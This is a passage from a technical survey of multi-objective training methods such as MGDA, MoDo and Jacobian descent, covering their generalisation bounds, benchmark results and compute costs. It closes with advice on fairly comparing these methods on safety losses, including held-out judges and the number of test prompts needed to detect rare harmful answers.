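The balanced model is Pareto-optimal, because no feature does better on one task without doing worse on another. But each task's loss averages only 0.57 over the other three models, so whatever the weights, at least one of those models has a weighted sum of 0.57 or less. The balanced model therefore never has the lowest weighted sum, and the same was true of model B in the earlier three-model example.

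The gradient of a weighted sum can still be zero at a balanced model. Here this happens with weights of 7/15 each on tasks 1 and 2 and 1/15 on task 3. However, the balanced model is a saddle point, where the weighted sum rises in some directions and falls in others. Moving the feature slightly towards task 1 and away from task 2 lowers the sum. Any small disturbance, such as mini-batch noise, therefore sends gradient descent away from the balanced model. Gradient descent continues until the losses are 0.35, 0.35 and 1, and the weighted sum has fallen from 0.65 to 0.39.

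Exact MGDA would stop at the balanced model, but would reach it only from suitable starting points. Minimising the worst of the three losses would also select this model. The example therefore counts against weighted sums without specifically favouring multi-gradient steps. It also gives no evidence of how often such gaps occur in practice. In the translation experiments, no method found a model beyond the front that the weighted sums had traced.

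### The price of following the common descent direction

Chen and colleagues, who introduced MoDo, describe a three-way trade-off between fitting the training data, generalising to new data and following the common descent direction. Their analysis of generalisation relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model.

To make this precise, let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let A(S) and A(S′) be the models that the algorithm produces from them. Write G_z(θ) for the matrix of all the objectives' gradients on a data point z. The stability constant ε satisfies

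ε² = max over z of [ average of ‖G_z(A(S)) − G_z(A(S′))‖² ]

where the average is over the algorithm's random choices. A small ε means that no single example has much influence, so the model can't have fitted the peculiarities of its training set very closely. With n training examples, Chen and colleagues prove that

expected gap in √R between new and training data ≤ 4ε + √(V/n)

Here R is the stationarity measure and V is the variance of the gradients from one data point to another.

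When the losses are strongly convex and the weights are fixed, gradient descent brings the models trained on S and S′ closer together. Take the one-parameter losses θ² and (θ − 1)², and suppose the two models are 0.1 apart, both between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.1 and the same fixed weights, each step shrinks the distance by a fifth, so it falls to about 0.01 after ten steps. Exact MGDA leaves the models 0.1 apart however long it runs, because every point between 0 and 1 is Pareto-stationary.

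MoDo can behave either way, depending on the step size η for its weights. If η shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the weights hardly change and the proof gives a strong stability bound. But the weights must change faster to follow the common descent direction, and the strong bound then no longer applies.

The best bound on √R for new data is proportional to n^(−1/2) with nearly fixed weights, and to n^(−1/6) if the steps must approach MGDA's. Halving the bound takes 4 times as much data in the first case and 64 times as much in the second. These are upper bounds, so the actual penalty for following MGDA's direction may be smaller. For nonconvex losses, the bound on the gap between training and new data is the same for fixed and changing weights, so the penalty comes from slower progress on the training data.

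None of this directly bounds the losses on new data, since a model can have a larger R and still have lower losses. But Chen and colleagues give an example, with two objectives and 20 training examples, in which the losses are affected too. MGDA reached the training data's Pareto front from every starting point, while the weighted sum got stuck from some of them. Yet MGDA's solution could do worse on the full data distribution than the weighted sum's less well-trained one. With so few examples, the training front differs from the true one, and reaching it exactly can mean fitting noise. MoDo did well on both the training data and the full distribution once η was carefully tuned.

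### A comparison from 2026

Huang and Chen tested MoRe on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures in 65 classes from four domains: art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs. Each domain is one task. They first trained a separate network for each domain, then measured how much accuracy a shared network lost:

average loss = mean over tasks of [ (separate accuracy − shared accuracy) / separate accuracy ] × 100%

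For example, SMG's accuracy on clip art was 74.89%, compared with 82.02% for the separate network, a relative loss of 8.7%. Its losses on the other three domains were between 1.7% and 4.2%, and its average loss across all four domains was 4.42%.

| Method | Average loss against separate networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic MGDA | 7.38% | 0.88 |
| Fixed equal weights | 4.63% | 3.47 |
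| SMG | 4.42% | 0.69 |
| CAGrad | 4.25% | 0.43 |
| MoCo | 3.37% | 0.69 |
| MoRe, fixed batch size | 3.07% | 0.39 |
| MoDo | 2.24% | 0.48 |
| MoRe, growing batches | 1.94% | 0.69 |

SMG leads fixed weights by only 0.21 points, far less than the standard deviation of 3.47 for fixed weights. SMG's advantage in reliability is clearer, since the results for fixed weights varied about five times as much as SMG's. A few poor runs could cause that, and Huang and Chen don't state how many runs they made.

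MoDo and MoRe have larger leads, but the baseline was a weighted sum with only equal weights, not tuned ones. MoRe's best version also used growing batches, so it may have processed more examples. Its lead of 0.30 points over MoDo is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

Deterministic MGDA did worst even though its gradients contain no mini-batch noise. This fits the argument that following the common descent direction closely can hurt generalisation. But mini-batch noise can reduce overfitting, so its absence could also explain the result.

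### What separate gradients cost

Training on a weighted sum takes one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per step, however many objectives the sum contains. Multi-gradient methods usually need one backward pass per objective and have to store every gradient.

In the translation experiments, training ran at 11.52 steps per second with the weighted sum and 4.81 with MGDA, so a full English–French–Chinese run takes about 13 hours with a weighted sum and 31 hours with MGDA. Xin and colleagues also tried using the extra time to train a network four times as deep with a weighted sum. It ran at 5.48 steps per second and improved the whole front.

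Training time can rise steeply with the number of objectives. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA's 40 tasks. With 50 robot-arm tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week. On CelebA, methods that used gradients at the shared network's output took only 1.05 to 2.4 times as long as the plain sum.

Tuning the weights also takes a lot of compute. The 54 runs behind one Pareto front for translation would take about 690 hours, compared with 184 hours for MGDA at six learning rates. The longer search gives the developer a choice of trade-offs, but with 40 objectives, trying even three weights for each would require about 10¹⁹ runs. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid search takes too much compute for general use.

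### Cheaper multi-gradient steps

PSMGD (periodic stochastic multi-gradient descent) reduces computation by recalculating the weights only occasionally. Between updates, it trains on a weighted sum using the latest weights, which takes one backward pass per step. With ten objectives and new weights every 20 steps, it needs 29 backward passes per cycle, compared with 200 for SMG and 20 for a fixed weighted sum. Old weights may no longer give a common descent direction, so the method works best when the weights change slowly. But if they hardly change, as in most of the translation runs, fixed weights may work just as well.

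Quinton and Rey's approach, Jacobian descent, can save memory. They propose computing the table of inner products that determines MGDA's weights, called the Gram matrix, layer by layer, without storing the full gradients. For one example and one fully connected layer, the gradient of objective i is the product of the layer's input a and a vector of error signals bᵢ. The inner product of two such gradients is

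‖a‖² (bᵢ · bⱼ)

If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient contains a million numbers, but the formula uses only vectors of length 1,000. Once the algorithm has chosen the weights, one more backward pass on the weighted sum gives the step. For a batch, the calculation must include every pair of examples, so it may save memory but not time.

JoGBa (joint gradient balancing), a 2025 method by Yang and Kwok, is meant to reduce the number of steps instead. It reorders the training examples so that their deviations from the average gradient cancel quickly. If four examples deviate by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the running total reaches 2 in that order but never exceeds 1 if the signs alternate. JoGBa searches for an order that balances all the objectives together. It still needs separate gradients, and better ordering can also help a weighted sum.

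### What a fair test on safety losses needs

The language-model comparisons described earlier mostly used a few preset weightings, and some used only equal weights. A fair test would give each method the same total computing time, including tuning. At the speeds in the translation experiments, six MGDA runs take as long as 14 weighted-sum runs, which is almost enough to try five weightings at three learning rates each. The test would also compare whole Pareto fronts, because a single average score favours the method that balances the objectives most like the score does.

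One extra training run would help separate the effect of changing the weights during training from the effect of choosing better ones. Researchers could record the multi-gradient method's weights, average them over the run and train a new model with those averages fixed. If the two models perform equally well, changing the weights during training did not improve performance. Reporting training losses as well as test scores would show whether any remaining gain came from better optimisation or from less overfitting.

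Researchers also need to measure safety in ways that avoid the weaknesses of the earlier studies. They should score language models with judges that weren't used in training, and test every image classifier, including the weighted-sum baseline, with AutoAttack.

Comparing models on rare failures requires many test prompts. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of harmful prompts and another to 0.5%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,700 independent prompts per model. Each method also needs several training runs, because testing one model on thousands of prompts can measure its failure rate precisely but doesn't show whether the method would produce a similar model again.
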